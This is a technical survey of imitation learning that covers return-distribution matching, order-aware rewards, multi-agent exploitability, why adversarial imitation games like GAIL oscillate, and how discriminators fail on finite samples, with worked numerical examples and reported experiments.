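People often care about the spread of outcomes as well as the average. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching*, give finance and driving as examples. They argue that standard imitation methods are risk-neutral because occupancy matching targets only the expected return.

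One common measure of risk is the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average return over the worst share α of outcomes. For α = ½, the two-choice expert has a CVaR of 0 and its copy has a CVaR of 0.5, so the copy is safer. But the copy is riskier than an expert that hedges by picking L then R or R then L. The hedging expert always earns exactly 1, yet it has the same occupancy measure as the two-choice expert and the same memoryless copy. That copy still has a CVaR of 0.5 and earns 0 in a quarter of its runs.

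Hedging like this is typical of risk-sensitive behaviour. How much risk someone should take next can depend on how much they have already gained or lost, and Lazzati and Metelli note that the best policy for CVaR generally depends on the past. An expert with a strong attitude to risk is therefore likely to need memory.

Santara et al. (2018) and Lacotte et al. (2019) tried to make imitation sensitive to risk by matching the CVaR at one chosen level along with the expected return. Lazzati and Metelli object that this covers only a narrow part of the return distribution, and that both algorithms still output memoryless policies. They propose matching the whole return distribution in Wasserstein distance. If that distance is at most ε, the expected returns differ by at most ε and the CVaRs at level α by at most ε/α.

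In the two-choice task, the copy's return distribution is 0.5 away from the expert's. A memoryless policy that picks L about 71% of the time reduces the distance to 0.41, but its average return is 1.41 instead of 1. Lazzati and Metelli constructed a three-step task, with rewards between 0 and 1 per step, and proved that every memoryless policy in it has a return distribution at least 0.5 away from the expert's, even if the policy can change its probabilities from step to step.

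They fix this by letting the policy also depend on the total reward so far. They proved that some such policy always matches the expert's return distribution exactly. In the two-choice task, a total of 1 after the first step means the learner picked L, so it can pick L again. Calculating the total requires the expert's reward function, which their main algorithms assume is known. This is a considerable restriction in a field that exists largely because rewards are hard to write down. They also analyse a version for unknown rewards, but it requires the transition probabilities and an oracle, an idealised routine that solves a hard subproblem.

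### The order of events

*Imitation Learning from a Single Temporally Misaligned Video* (Huey, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies tasks in which a robot must reach several subgoals in order, such as grasping a stick before pushing a bottle with it. The learner has one video of the task, with no record of the actions. Several existing methods treat the video's frames and the frames of the learner's run as two distributions, and reward the learner for a low transport cost between them. Each frame has equal weight, so each distribution is in effect the undiscounted state occupancy of a single run.

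Such a reward does not depend on the order in which the learner visits states. In a small grid example, a learner that visits the subgoals in reverse earns as much as one that visits them correctly. Discounting would help only slightly, because it gives earlier steps only a little more weight. If γ = 0.99 and a run visits two states one step apart, the first gets 50.3% of their combined weight and the second gets 49.7%. Reversing the order swaps these shares.

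Frame matching also preserves something that these tasks don't need, which is how long the expert spends on each part. A demonstrator may pause before picking up a tool, and a learner that matches the frames has to pause too. Researchers have tried to correct this in two ways, and Huey and colleagues found a counterexample to each:

- Dynamic time warping matches frames in order but lets many learner frames match one video frame, so the learner can wait at an intermediate subgoal and still earn a high reward.
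- TemporalOT allows matches only between frames at similar times, so it fails when the learner and the demonstrator work at different speeds.

Their own reward, ORCA, keeps track of how much of the video the learner has completed in order. Let P(t,j) be a score between 0 and 1 for how closely the learner's frame at time t resembles video frame j. The coverage C(t,j) measures how well the learner has completed frames 1 to j by time t:

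C(t,j) = max{C(t−1,j), C(t,j−1) × P(t,j)}

The first term preserves earlier progress. The second gives credit for frame j only to the extent that the learner has already covered the earlier frames. The reward at time t is the coverage of all frames except the last, multiplied by the current resemblance to the last frame. With two subgoals and scores close to 0 or 1, a learner that reaches the second subgoal first receives almost no reward until it reaches the first and then returns to the second.

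Huey and colleagues tested ORCA on ten simulated manipulation tasks. They kept the first fifth of each video at its original speed and accelerated the rest by a factor of five to ten. The scores below are average returns as a share of the expert's:

| Reward | Average score |
|---|---|
| Dynamic time warping | 0.01 |
| Optimal transport | 0.04 |
| TemporalOT | 0.11 |
| Distance threshold for each subgoal | 0.16 |
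| ORCA | 0.50 |

On four tasks with a simulated humanoid, scored by the number of successful time steps, ORCA averaged 43.3 and TemporalOT averaged 6.55. The researchers trained ORCA on TemporalOT's reward for the first half of each run. Skipping that stage raised ORCA's humanoid average to 62.9, because TemporalOT had failed almost completely on those tasks. It made little difference on the manipulation tasks with altered speeds, but with unaltered videos it lowered ORCA's manipulation score from 0.57 to 0.33.

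These are large improvements, but the experiments changed the speed of the demonstrations, so they test tolerance to timing at least as much as sensitivity to order. ORCA also doesn't guarantee the right order in practice. In the stick task, a policy trained without the first stage went straight to the bottle. Because the arm started near the stick, it earned partial credit for the early frames without grasping the stick. ORCA scored about zero on one task, which involved pushing a small object to a target.

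### States the expert never visits

A learner whose occupancy perfectly matches the expert's may do anything in states the expert never visits. Laroche and colleagues call this unimportant because a policy almost surely never reaches those states. That is correct as long as the match is exact and the environment stays the same.

A learner that approximately matches the expert's occupancy measure may spend up to ε/2 of its discounted time in states the expert never visits. The return-gap bound already covers the resulting loss, however badly the learner behaves there. With ε = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and R_max = 1, the total loss is at most 1 out of a largest possible return of 100. But the learner has to estimate ε from a limited number of demonstrations, which creates further problems.

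The bound does not apply if the starting distribution or the transition probabilities change after training. For example, a driving policy may match an expert who always stays in the middle of the lane. If a gust of wind that never occurred in training pushes the car to the edge, the matched occupancy does not determine how the policy will steer. Two learners with identical occupancies in the original environment could steer in opposite directions.

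### Other agents can exploit the gaps

In a task with several agents, the other agents are part of each agent's environment, and they can change their behaviour deliberately. Bergerault and colleagues study games in which the players share a state and each has its own reward. The demonstrations come from a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no player can gain by changing its policy alone. The researchers use the Nash gap to measure how exploitable the learned policies are. This gap is the most that any one player could gain by switching policy while the rest keep theirs, so it is zero at an equilibrium.

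They show that the learned policies can match the experts' joint occupancy measure exactly and still have a Nash gap proportional to 1/(1−γ). This is the worst possible gap up to a constant, because when rewards are between −1 and 1, no gap can exceed 2/(1−γ). The construction adapts an earlier one by Tang and colleagues and relies on a state that the experts never visit.

Suppose player 1 could leave the usual path, but would gain nothing by doing so because of how player 2's expert policy would respond. Player 1 therefore never leaves, and the demonstrations contain no example of the response, so player 2's learned policy may respond differently. If player 1 gets no reward on the usual path, and the learned response gives it a reward of 1 at every step from the third onwards, then leaving is worth about 98 when γ = 0.99. The ordinary return gap between the learned policies and the experts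 is still zero, because it is calculated with every player following the learned policies.

If the experts visit every state, matching their states and actions exactly recovers their policies, and the Nash gap is zero. Matching states alone is not enough even then. In a cooperative game with three states, Bergerault and colleagues found learned policies that spend a third of their time in each state, as the experts do, but take different actions. The second player averages a reward of −1 per step, while the experts average ⅔. Methods that learn from video without recorded actions can make this kind of error.

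In some games, an arbitrarily small cloning error can also change a player's best response completely, even when the experts visit every state. Bergerault and colleagues obtain a useful guarantee when each expert's policy is a dominant strategy, meaning it is best for that player whatever the others do. With n players and a cloning error of ε_c, the Nash gap is then at most 2nε_c/(1−γ)². For two players, γ = 0.9 and ε_c = 0.001, this bound is 0.4. Dominant strategies are a strong assumption, because in many games the best action depends on what the others do.

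### Adding history to the state

One could object that the two-choice example uses a badly chosen state. If the state includes all earlier states and actions, every expert is memoryless by definition. The learner's state at the second step is then either "after L" or "after R", and a policy that matches the expert's occupancy of these larger states repeats its first choice. More generally, an exact match reproduces the expert's whole distribution of runs, including the order of events and the spread of returns. In text generation, the state normally includes the history already.

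The reply is correct in principle, but the number of histories grows exponentially with their length. With 10 states and 4 actions, there are over 100 million possible histories of five state-action pairs. Under the guarantee of Foster and colleagues, the number of demonstrations required for a policy stored as a table is proportional to the number of states, because log N equals the number of states times the logarithm of the number of actions. A task with one state and two actions has 1,048,575 histories over 20 steps, so replacing the state with the history raises the requirement about a millionfold.

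This figure is an upper bound, and a policy that treats similar histories alike may need far less. For policies that are linear in d features, the requirement grows with d instead of with the number of histories. Whether a neural network generalises this well from one history to another depends on the task.

In some cases, though, no algorithm can avoid needing many demonstrations. Lazzati and Metelli consider learners that must match the expert's return distribution in total variation, which is half the L1 distance. They construct tasks with S states and T steps in which any algorithm given (S−1)^(T−1) − 1 demonstrations has an expected error of at least 1/(2e), or about 0.18, even if it knows the reward and the transition probabilities. With 11 states and five steps, that is 9,999 demonstrations. They therefore use the Wasserstein distance, which counts a return that is slightly off as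 a small error.

A more compact option is to add only a summary of the history that matters, such as the running total of rewards or ORCA's coverage. Even a running total can take exponentially many values if every history gives a different one, so Lazzati and Metelli round each reward to a multiple of θ. The total then takes about T/θ values, and the rounding shifts the return distribution by at most Tθ. For ten steps and θ = 0.01, that is about 1,000 values and an error of at most 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 10. This approach requires knowing which summary to use. For example, a total that counts only the reward for speed would not help a learner reproduce an expert that hedges against running out of fuel.

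Including a longer history in the state also creates more states that the expert never visits. In a three-step version of the two-choice task, if the expert always repeats its first choice, the history "L, then R" never occurs in the demonstrations. A learner that chooses R after L by mistake has no example of what to do next, although the original state, without the history, appears in every demonstration.

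## Why can the game fail to settle?

Although the imitation game has a saddle point, two players who take small steps may never reach it. This can happen even with exact occupancy measures, and estimating them from samples makes the problem worse.

### A game that spirals outwards

Consider a task with one decision and two actions. The expert takes the first action with probability 0.8, and the learner takes it with probability p. The reward player attaches a reward w to the first action and zero to the second, so the learner's return minus the expert's is

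w(p − 0.8)

The learner tries to raise this payoff and the reward player tries to lower it. The saddle point is p = 0.8 and w = 0. If each player follows its own gradient with step size η, the updates are

p ← p + ηw

w ← w − η(p − 0.8)

If both players update at the same time and we add the squares of the new p − 0.8 and w, the cross terms cancel and the sum is (1 + η²) times its old value. Each step therefore multiplies the distance from the solution by √(1 + η²). With η = 0.1, the distance grows by 0.5% per step, and over 100 steps it grows by a factor of 1.64.

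| Step | p | w | Distance from the solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.100 |
| 16 | 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.108 |
| 32 | 0.92 | −0.01 | 0.117 |
| 47 | 0.80 | −0.13 | 0.126 |
| 63 | 0.66 | 0.00 | 0.137 |
| 100 | 0.94 | −0.08 | 0.164 |

While p is below 0.8, the reward player keeps raising w, which pushes p up. But w is at its highest when p reaches 0.8, so p overshoots and keeps rising until w falls below zero. One full cycle takes about 63 steps. The swings grow, and after about 140 steps p hits its upper limit of 1, where the formula no longer applies.

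Smaller steps slow the spiral but don't reverse it. With η = 0.01, the players need ten times as many steps to travel as far around the circle, and their distance from the solution grows by 5% instead of 64%. Taking turns, as GAIL does, helps more. If the reward player responds to the learner's new p instead of the old one, the players no longer drift outward, but they still circle the solution indefinitely.

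The payoff does not measure progress either. It is zero whenever p = 0.8 or w = 0, which happens four times per lap, so a training loss near zero does not mean that the players have converged.

### Averages, best responses and entropy

The average of p is much more stable than its latest value. Adding up the updates to w shows that the average over the first T steps differs from 0.8 by (w₀ − w_T)/(ηT), where w₀ and w_T are the first and last weights. If w stays bounded, this difference shrinks in proportion to 1/T. In the run above, p averages 0.808 over the first 100 steps, although its last value is 0.94.

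A more general version of this result uses the idea of regret. A player's regret is its total loss minus the loss of the best single choice it could have made in hindsight, and a no-regret method makes the average regret per round approach zero. Gradient steps of a suitably small size have this property on a bounded problem with linear losses. Suppose the policy player's average regret is at most ε, and the reward player always chooses the worst reward for the current policy. Then

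- the worst-case gap of the averaged policy is no larger than the average of the individual policies' worst-case gaps, because the gap is linear in the occupancy measure;
- that average exceeds the average gap of the best fixed policy by at most ε;
- the best fixed policy does at least as well as the expert's own policy, which has a gap of zero.

The averaged policy is therefore within ε of the expert under every reward in the class. Swamy and colleagues proved that, for finite problems, the number of rounds needed is polynomial in 1/ε, the length of the task, and the logarithms of the numbers of states and actions. But in each round, one player must compute a complete best response.

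Averaging is also difficult in practice because the learner must average the policies' occupancy measures, and averaging the weights of neural networks does not do this. The learner can instead store all its past policies and pick one at random before each run, but each run then comes from a policy that may be far from the expert's.

The cycle goes away without averaging if the reward player, rather than the learner, always best-responds. If w is limited to between −1 and 1, the reward player chooses w = 1 when p is below 0.8 and w = −1 when p is above 0.8, so the learner is minimising |p − 0.8|. With steps of 0.04 from 0.70, p moves to 0.74, 0.78 and 0.82, then back to 0.78. It stays within one step of the solution, and shrinking the steps makes it converge. However, the discriminator needs full training before every policy update, and a discriminator that separates the two players' data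 perfectly may give the policy little guidance.

If the learner best-responds instead, p jumps to 1 whenever w is positive and to 0 whenever w is negative, so only its average can approach 0.8. In a longer task, each jump also requires solving a reinforcement learning problem. Swamy and colleagues add an entropy bonus in this case to extract a single policy. With a bonus of λ times the entropy, the best response is p = 1/(1 + e^(−w/λ)), which changes smoothly with w.

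Entropy also damps the cycle when both players take small steps. It opposes increases in p more strongly as p rises, so the learner slows down before w changes sign. With λ = 0.1 and η = 0.1, a small initial distance from the solution shrinks to roughly 7% in 100 steps. The solution still has p = 0.8, but w is now 0.14 instead of zero. Matching a fully deterministic expert would require an infinite w.

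### A reward that is only locally right

Diwan, Tateo and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Region Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace the instability of adversarial imitation to its departure from dual ascent. They identify two related problems:

- The discriminator's reward is only a local correction to the learner's latest policy. In maximum causal entropy IRL, the reward carries over from one update to the next, and optimising it fully at the end of training reproduces the expert's behaviour.
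- The policy takes only a few gradient steps on each reward, so it is never optimal for the reward it has just been given.

The second problem removes the guarantee of progress. The gradient of the dual function G(r) depends on the best response to r. A partly trained policy gives a different gradient, and following it can move G in the wrong direction. The divergence between the occupancy measures may not fall either, because the discriminator is also partly trained.

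Even with a perfect discriminator, the game can fail to settle if the policy changes too much at each update. In the one-decision task, if the learner takes the first action half the time, GAIL's rewards are 0.96 for the first action and 0.34 for the second. A learner that fully optimises these rewards always takes the first action. The second action then appears only in the expert's data, so the next discriminator gives it an unlimited reward and the learner switches to it every time. The learner then keeps alternating between the two actions.

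Arenz and Neumann (2020) had similarly warned in *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* that the discriminator's reward quickly becomes invalid if the policy update is too greedy, and that convergence proofs for adversarial methods require small policy updates. The original GAN proof, for example, alternates a fully trained discriminator with small generator updates. In practice, researchers also keep the discriminator's updates small, because a fully trained discriminator can leave the generator with almost no gradient.

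A trust region limits this kind of overshooting, which is one reason GAIL's TRPO step is useful. But the learner then needs more updates, each with fresh data from the environment. Diwan and colleagues' algorithm, TRIRL, also uses a trust region but corrects the reward after each step so that the new policy is optimal for the corrected reward.

But a local reward cannot fully explain why the game fails to settle. In the spiral above, both players move away from the solution even though they follow exact gradients and w carries over from step to step.

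### What researchers have proved about GAIL

The guarantees for general problems are weak. Chen and others showed in 2020 that alternating gradient updates reach a stationary point, where the updates no longer change either player, but this may not be the global solution. Proofs of stronger guarantees rely on further assumptions about the environment, the reward or the networks.

**Linear systems with quadratic costs.** *On the Global Convergence of Imitation Learning* (Cai, Hong and colleagues, 2019) proves that alternating gradient steps converge to a unique saddle point for the linear-quadratic regulator. In this standard control problem, the next state is a linear function of the state and action, and the cost is quadratic in both. The number of steps needed to bring a squared gradient measure below ε is proportional to 1/ε. Close to the solution, under further conditions, the error falls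 by at least a fixed proportion each step.

The proof starts from a policy that keeps the system stable and places a strongly convex penalty on the cost parameters, meaning one that curves upwards by at least a fixed amount everywhere. The cost player's steps must be small enough, relative to the policy's steps, to keep the system stable, but large enough for the convergence argument to hold. A further condition on the allowed costs ensures that some ratio of step sizes meets both requirements.

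*When Will Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning Algorithms Attain Global Convergence* (Guan, Xu and Liang, 2020) allows any environment with finitely many states and actions in which the influence of the starting state fades quickly. The reward can be nonlinear, but the objective must be strongly concave in the reward's parameters. The paper's algorithms train the reward to a set accuracy before each policy step, so the reward player comes close to best-responding.

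Guan and colleagues compare four kinds of policy update. After T policy steps, the error is of order 1/√T in most cases, but trust-region updates on a regularised version of the task reduce it to order 1/T, up to logarithmic factors. The number of samples needed to reach an error of ε ranges from order 1/ε² for those updates to order 1/ε⁴ for the slowest methods. For ε = 0.01, ignoring constants and logarithms, the range is from ten thousand samples to a hundred million.

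*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning with Neural Networks* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2020) analyses two-layer networks for the policy and the reward. The reward takes one gradient step at a time, and the policy takes a natural gradient step, which accounts for how much a change in the parameters alters the action probabilities. A separate network estimates the Q-values. The largest return gap over the reward class falls at a rate of 1/√T. The analysis keeps all the parameters within a fixed distance of their random starting values. Guan and colleagues note that the networks' capacity limits how close the policy can get to the optimum. Zhang and colleagues describe their environments as general, but Guan and colleagues classify them as a linear type with infinitely many dimensions.

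The one-decision game shows why the penalty on the reward matters in the first two proofs. A penalty of μw²/2 pulls w towards zero by ημw at each step. With μ = 0.5 and η = 0.1, the distance from the solution falls to about 13% of its starting value in 100 steps. The penalty does not change the solution.

In larger problems the penalty can affect the answer. Guan and colleagues guarantee only that the return gap is at most ε plus the largest value of the penalty, so a stronger penalty gives a looser guarantee. Cai and colleagues show that the saddle point reproduces the expert's policy without a penalty, but they use one to prove convergence.

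### Controlling the discriminator

*C-GAIL* (Luo, Pearce and colleagues, 2024) uses control theory to study the same problem. It writes GAIL as differential equations that describe how the discriminator and the policy change when the steps are infinitely small. An equilibrium is a point where neither changes. The desired outcome is a policy equal to the expert's and a discriminator that outputs ½ everywhere.

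They prove that GAIL with an entropy bonus does not converge to this point. When the discriminator outputs ½ everywhere, every state-action pair has the same reward, so the entropy bonus pulls the policy away from the expert towards more random behaviour. In the one-decision task with λ = 0.1, GAIL's solution is p ≈ 0.76 instead of 0.8.

This result shows where the solution lies but doesn't explain oscillation, because a learner could move steadily to 0.76 and stop. Ho and Ermon's objective rewards entropy as well as closeness to the expert, so some bias is expected. Setting λ to zero, as Ho and Ermon did in all but one of their tasks, removes the bias. The proofs by the other three groups mostly leave out the entropy bonus too, so they don't contradict Luo and colleagues.

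To stabilise training, Luo and colleagues add a controller, an extra term in each player's update. The discriminator's term is −k(D − ½), which pulls its output towards ½, just as the penalty above pulls w towards zero. The policy's term cancels the forces that would push the policy away from the expert. Luo and colleagues prove that, with suitable constants, players that start close enough to the desired outcome converge to it.

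The proof covers only runs of a single step, where the policy cannot affect which states it reaches. It also treats each action's probability as a separate variable, although the probabilities must sum to 1. Without the controller and with λ = 0, the equations would increase every action's probability at once when D = ½.

The policy's controller also requires the expert's action probabilities, which the learner is trying to find. C-GAIL therefore drops that controller and keeps only a penalty on the discriminator, (k/2)(D − ½)². This version has no convergence guarantee, even in the one-step setting.

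It nevertheless worked well in experiments. The researchers first added the penalty to ordinary GAIL on five simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, and left all other settings unchanged. The table gives average returns and standard deviations:

| | Expert | Behavioural cloning | GAIL | C-GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 2408 ± 110 | 1937 ± 227 | 2087 ± 187 | 2411 ± 21 |
| Half-Cheetah | 3465 ± 162 | 3465 ± 151 | 3293 ± 239 | 3435 ± 50 |
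| Hopper | 2631 ± 19 | 2830 ± 265 | 2579 ± 85 | 2636 ± 8 |
| Swimmer | 298 ± 1 | 298 ± 1 | 295 ± 3 | 298 ± 0 |
| Walker2d | 2631 ± 112 | 2672 ± 95 | 2589 ± 121 | 2633 ± 12 |

C-GAIL improves consistency more than average return. Its average return exceeds GAIL's by more than 5% only on Ant, but its standard deviation is at most a quarter of GAIL's on every robot. Cloning's average return was at least as high as C-GAIL's on every robot except Ant, so most of these tasks are a weak test of whether adversarial training is worth the effort.

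A second experiment used GAIL-DAC, a more sample-efficient variant, with four demonstrations and five random seeds. The penalty made training converge about five times faster on Hopper and twice as fast on Half-Cheetah. It cut the range of oscillation to about a tenth on Ant and less than a third on Walker2d. By the end of training, the Wasserstein distance between the learner's states and the expert's was less than half that of GAIL-DAC without the penalty on all five tasks. In tests with ordinary GAIL, values of k from 0.1 to 10 all reduced oscillation, so the method does not seem to need careful tuning.

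### Cheaper best responses

Swamy and colleagues based practical algorithms on their no-regret analysis. AdRIL builds its reward from the learner's runs in all previous rounds, so one unusual policy cannot change it much. It trains the policy with entropy-regularised reinforcement learning. AdVIL, which matches Q-values using only the demonstrations, gives the reward a higher learning rate than the policy so that the reward player stays close to a best response. In tests on simulated robots with five runs per algorithm, AdRIL outperformed GAIL in every environment, and AdVIL matched ValueDICE with about a tenth of the computation.

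Finding the policy's best response is still the most demanding part of methods like AdRIL, mainly because it requires exploration. In the earlier 20-step tree example, a learner may have to try every trajectory to find the expert's. *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that this effort is wasteful, because the adversarial reward is designed to be low away from the expert's path. Yet a standard reinforcement learning algorithm has to discover this by trial and error.

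One solution is to start the learner in states taken from the demonstrations. In the tree, it can begin just before the last decision and compare two actions, then move back one step at a time and do the same, which takes 40 trials in total. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2023) proves that using the expert's state distribution instead of exploring globally can give an exponential speedup, and reports substantial speedups on continuous control tasks. However, this kind of reset is impractical if nobody can easily put the robot into a chosen state.

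Other methods use the expert's data without resets. Hybrid inverse reinforcement learning (Ren et al., 2024) trains the policy on a mixture of the expert's data and the learner's own. *Accelerating Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Expert Bootstrapping* (2024) adds the expert's transitions to the learner's replay buffer, the store of past experience it trains on. It also uses the expert's next action, instead of the learner's, when estimating the value of states the expert visited. Both changes sped up learning on MuJoCo tasks. All of these methods make a best response easier to compute without changing the game, so they make the stable order of play more practical.

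### Pretraining both players

Cloning the expert first and using adversarial training only for refinement helps little in practice, and the cloned policy often gets worse early in that training. The one-decision game shows how this can happen. If the learner starts at exactly p = 0.8 but the reward player starts at w = 0.1, the distance from the solution is again 0.1. The reward moves the policy away from 0.8, and after 16 steps p is about 0.91.

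Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, found the same problem in a bound on the return gap for finite tasks. One term depends on how far the initial policy is from the expert's, and cloning reduces it. Another depends on the initial reward's error in measuring the gap between the expert and the initial policy. Cloning doesn't reduce this error when the reward starts at random. The error's contribution to the bound is divided by the number of training rounds, so it matters most early in training.

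Their solution, CoPT-AIL, also takes the initial reward from the cloned policy, as r(s,a) = log π(a|s). To see why this works, suppose the expert follows a softmax policy. With no discounting, the soft value equations give

log π_E(a|s) = r(s,a) − V(s) + Σ_{s′} P(s′|s,a) V(s′)

The right-hand side is the expert's true reward plus reward shaping. When we add the rewards along a run, the V terms cancel in expectation except at the starting state, which has the same distribution for every policy. Using the log-probability as the reward therefore gives the same difference in return between any two policies as the true reward does. The discounted version holds in the A/B example, where staying has a reward of about −0.06 and V(A) is 1.61, since −0.06 − 1.61 + 0.9 × 1.61 ≈ −0.22 ≈ log 0.8.

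With this initial reward, the reward error in the bound shrinks as the number of demonstrations grows. But the bound also contains a factor C, the largest ratio, over all states, of how often the clone visits a state to how often the expert does. Compounding errors can lead the clone to a state the expert never visits, in which case C is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee.

Xu and colleagues tested CoPT-AIL on eight simulated control tasks, with three random seeds each, against methods that included hybrid IRL and the 2023 method of Swamy and colleagues. CoPT-AIL learned at least as fast as the existing adversarial methods on all eight tasks, and on four it came close to expert performance with far fewer interactions. Pretraining only the policy was about as slow as no pretraining and was unstable on two tasks, while pretraining both the policy and the reward made learning faster and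 more stable. Three seeds are few for judging stability, but the result agrees with the theory that a random initial reward loses much of the benefit of cloning.

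## What goes wrong when occupancies are compared from samples?

In practice, a discriminator compares two finite sets of state-action pairs instead of two occupancy measures, and the expert's set is often small. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) note in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* that GAIL can work with about 200 expert pairs on most MuJoCo tasks. GAIL's usual discriminator has two hidden layers of 100 units each, so it has over 10,000 weights and can easily memorise 200 points. Memorisation causes problems even if the learner's policy doesn't change, so these problems are separate from the cycling described earlier.

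### Samples that a classifier can separate

The support of a distribution is the region where it places probability. If the expert's and the learner's supports do not overlap, the Jensen-Shannon divergence stays at log 2, as in the earlier example of two positions on a line, and both KL divergences are infinite. Arjovsky and Bottou (2017), in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, proved that the divergences usually take these same values when both supports are thin surfaces in a higher-dimensional space, even if the surfaces cross. There is then a perfect discriminator that outputs 1 on the expert's data and 0 on the learner's, and it is constant around almost every point.

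Arjovsky and Bottou demonstrated this with images. They trained a GAN for 1, 10 or 25 passes through the data, froze the generator, and trained a new discriminator from scratch. Its accuracy reached 100%, sometimes in fewer than 50 steps, even when the generated images looked very good.

Finite samples make occupancies even easier to separate. With continuous states, two sets of samples from the same policy almost never share a point, so a flexible classifier can tell them apart perfectly. *Non-parametric estimation of Jensen-Shannon Divergence in Generative Adversarial Network training* (2017) describes the flat discriminator as an inevitable result of replacing the true objective with an average over samples.

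A flat discriminator gives a GAN's generator no gradient to learn from. A GAIL policy receives only the discriminator's output D, converted into a reward. If D is 0 on every state-action pair the learner visits, the reward −log(1−D) is also 0 and gives the policy no signal for choosing between actions. The alternative reward log D instead varies too much, falling without limit as D approaches 0. Moving from D = 0.001 to D = 0.0001 lowers it by 2.3, although both values mean that the pair almost certainly came from the learner.

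### Limiting the discriminator

One remedy is to limit how sharply the discriminator can change. A function is Lipschitz with constant L if its output changes by at most L times the distance between two inputs. Suppose the expert is always at position 0 on a line and the learner is at position 3. Without a limit, the best discriminator's log-odds are infinity at 0 and minus infinity at 3. If the log-odds must be Lipschitz with constant 1, the best discriminator's log-odds fall in a straight line from 1.5 at the expert to −1.5 at the learner. The reward −log(1−D) is then 0.20 at position 3, 0.47 at position 2, 0.97 at position 1 and 1.70 at position 0, so every step towards the expert increases the reward.

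Researchers impose such limits in several ways:

- A gradient penalty adds a cost when the slope of the discriminator differs from a target, usually at random points between expert and learner samples.
- Spectral normalisation rescales each layer's weights so that the layer cannot magnify differences between inputs.
- An information bottleneck adds noise to the discriminator's internal description of its input and limits how much information about the input can get through. An adaptive version tightens the limit whenever too much gets through.

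Blondé, Strasser and Kalousis (2020), in *Lipschitzness Is All You Need To Tame Off-policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, found that their method learned nothing without a Lipschitz limit on the reward, at least on the modest hardware they used. Of the simple techniques they compared, the gradient penalty offered the best trade-off. They also showed that sharp changes in the reward can compound into much larger changes in the Q-values. If the reward has Lipschitz constant L, the distance between two nearby states grows by at most a factor C per step, and γC is below 1, then the Q-values have a Lipschitz constant of at most L/(1−γC). With γ = 0.99 and C = 1, this bound is 100 times the reward's constant, so the limit on the reward has to be fairly tight.

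In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) disagreed that an explicit limit is necessary. They got excellent results without one on Half-Cheetah, Hopper, Walker2d and Ant, four of the five tasks that Blondé and colleagues had used. Regularisation mattered on harder tasks, such as the humanoid and a simulated five-fingered hand. Spectral normalisation was the best overall, but dropout (switching off random units during training) and weight decay (shrinking the weights), both standard in supervised learning, came close.

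Blondé and colleagues replied that dropout and weight decay also make a network smoother, though less directly. Orsini and colleagues also found that, without an explicit regulariser, the best learning rate for the discriminator was 0.000001, 100 to 300 times lower than the best rate for the policy. This helps explain the disagreement, because a discriminator that learns this slowly has little chance to become perfect. Both groups therefore restrained the discriminator, and the evidence does not show that a Lipschitz limit is the only way to do it.

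### Rewards that favour long or short runs

Implementations commonly use one of three formulas to turn the discriminator's output, D, into a reward. GAIL uses −log(1−D), which is always positive. Some versions use log D, which is always negative. AIRL uses log D − log(1−D), which can have either sign and is zero when D = ½. If every run lasts equally long, adding a constant to the reward doesn't change which policy is best. But in many tasks a run ends early when the robot falls or reaches its goal, and most implementations give zero reward from then on. The sign of the reward then affects whether training favors longer or shorter runs.

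Kostrikov and colleagues illustrate this with a task that has two ordinary states and a goal. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. The learner goes from state 1 to state 2, back to state 1, to state 2 again, and then to the goal. Half of each run's steps go from state 1 to state 2, so D = ½ for that step. The step to the goal makes up half of the expert's run and a quarter of the learner's, so D = ⅔. The expert never goes back to state 1, so D = 0 for the learner's step back. GAIL's rewards for these three steps are therefore 0.69, 1.10 and 0.

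With γ = 0.99, the expert's direct route has a return of 1.78, while the learner's detour has a return of 2.44. If the rewards stay fixed, circling forever has a return of 34.8. Although the discriminator is optimal for these two runs, its reward gives a higher return for never finishing the task than for either route.

When the reward is log D, the learner has a reason to end the run early. Suppose the expert walks for 1,000 steps and the learner imitates it perfectly, so that D = ½ throughout. Each step gives a reward of −0.69, for a discounted total of about −69. A learner that falls on its first step, with D = 0.01, gets −4.6. AIRL's reward does not have this problem once the learner matches the expert, but early in training the discriminator can easily distinguish the learner's behaviour from the expert's. If D = 0.1, each step gives a reward of −2.2, so the learner again has a reason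 to end the run early.

Kostrikov and colleagues also ran GAIL with a discriminator that always output ½, so that every step earned a reward of 0.69. The policy used no demonstrations, yet on Hopper, a one-legged robot whose run ends when it falls, it reached about a third of the expert's score and outperformed behavioural cloning. A good score on such a task is therefore weak evidence that the algorithm has imitated the expert.

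Their remedy is to add an absorbing state, which the agent enters when a run ends and never leaves. The discriminator learns a reward for this state as it does for any other, and both the discriminator and the policy receive an extra input indicating whether a state is absorbing. In the example, suppose each recorded run ends with one absorbing entry. This entry makes up a third of the expert's record and a fifth of the learner's, so its reward is 0.98 per step, and staying there forever is worth 98.1. The other rewards also change, so the direct route is now worth 97.7, the detour 96.4 and circling forever 30.5, which is the right order.

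Experiments support this. Kostrikov and colleagues recorded people moving a simulated robot arm to a block as quickly as possible. With GAIL's reward and no absorbing states, the learner failed completely despite having 600 demonstrations, while their full method, DAC, learned the task quickly. Orsini and colleagues found that GAIL's reward did much better than the other rewards on tasks where longer runs meant better performance, but this advantage disappeared once they added absorbing states.

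### Details that have nothing to do with the task

The discriminator can use any difference between the two sets of data, including differences the learner cannot change. Suppose a camera records the expert in daylight and the learner at night. The brightness alone identifies the source, so the Jensen-Shannon divergence is log 2 for every policy. More demonstrations recorded in daylight would not help, because the underlying distributions differ.

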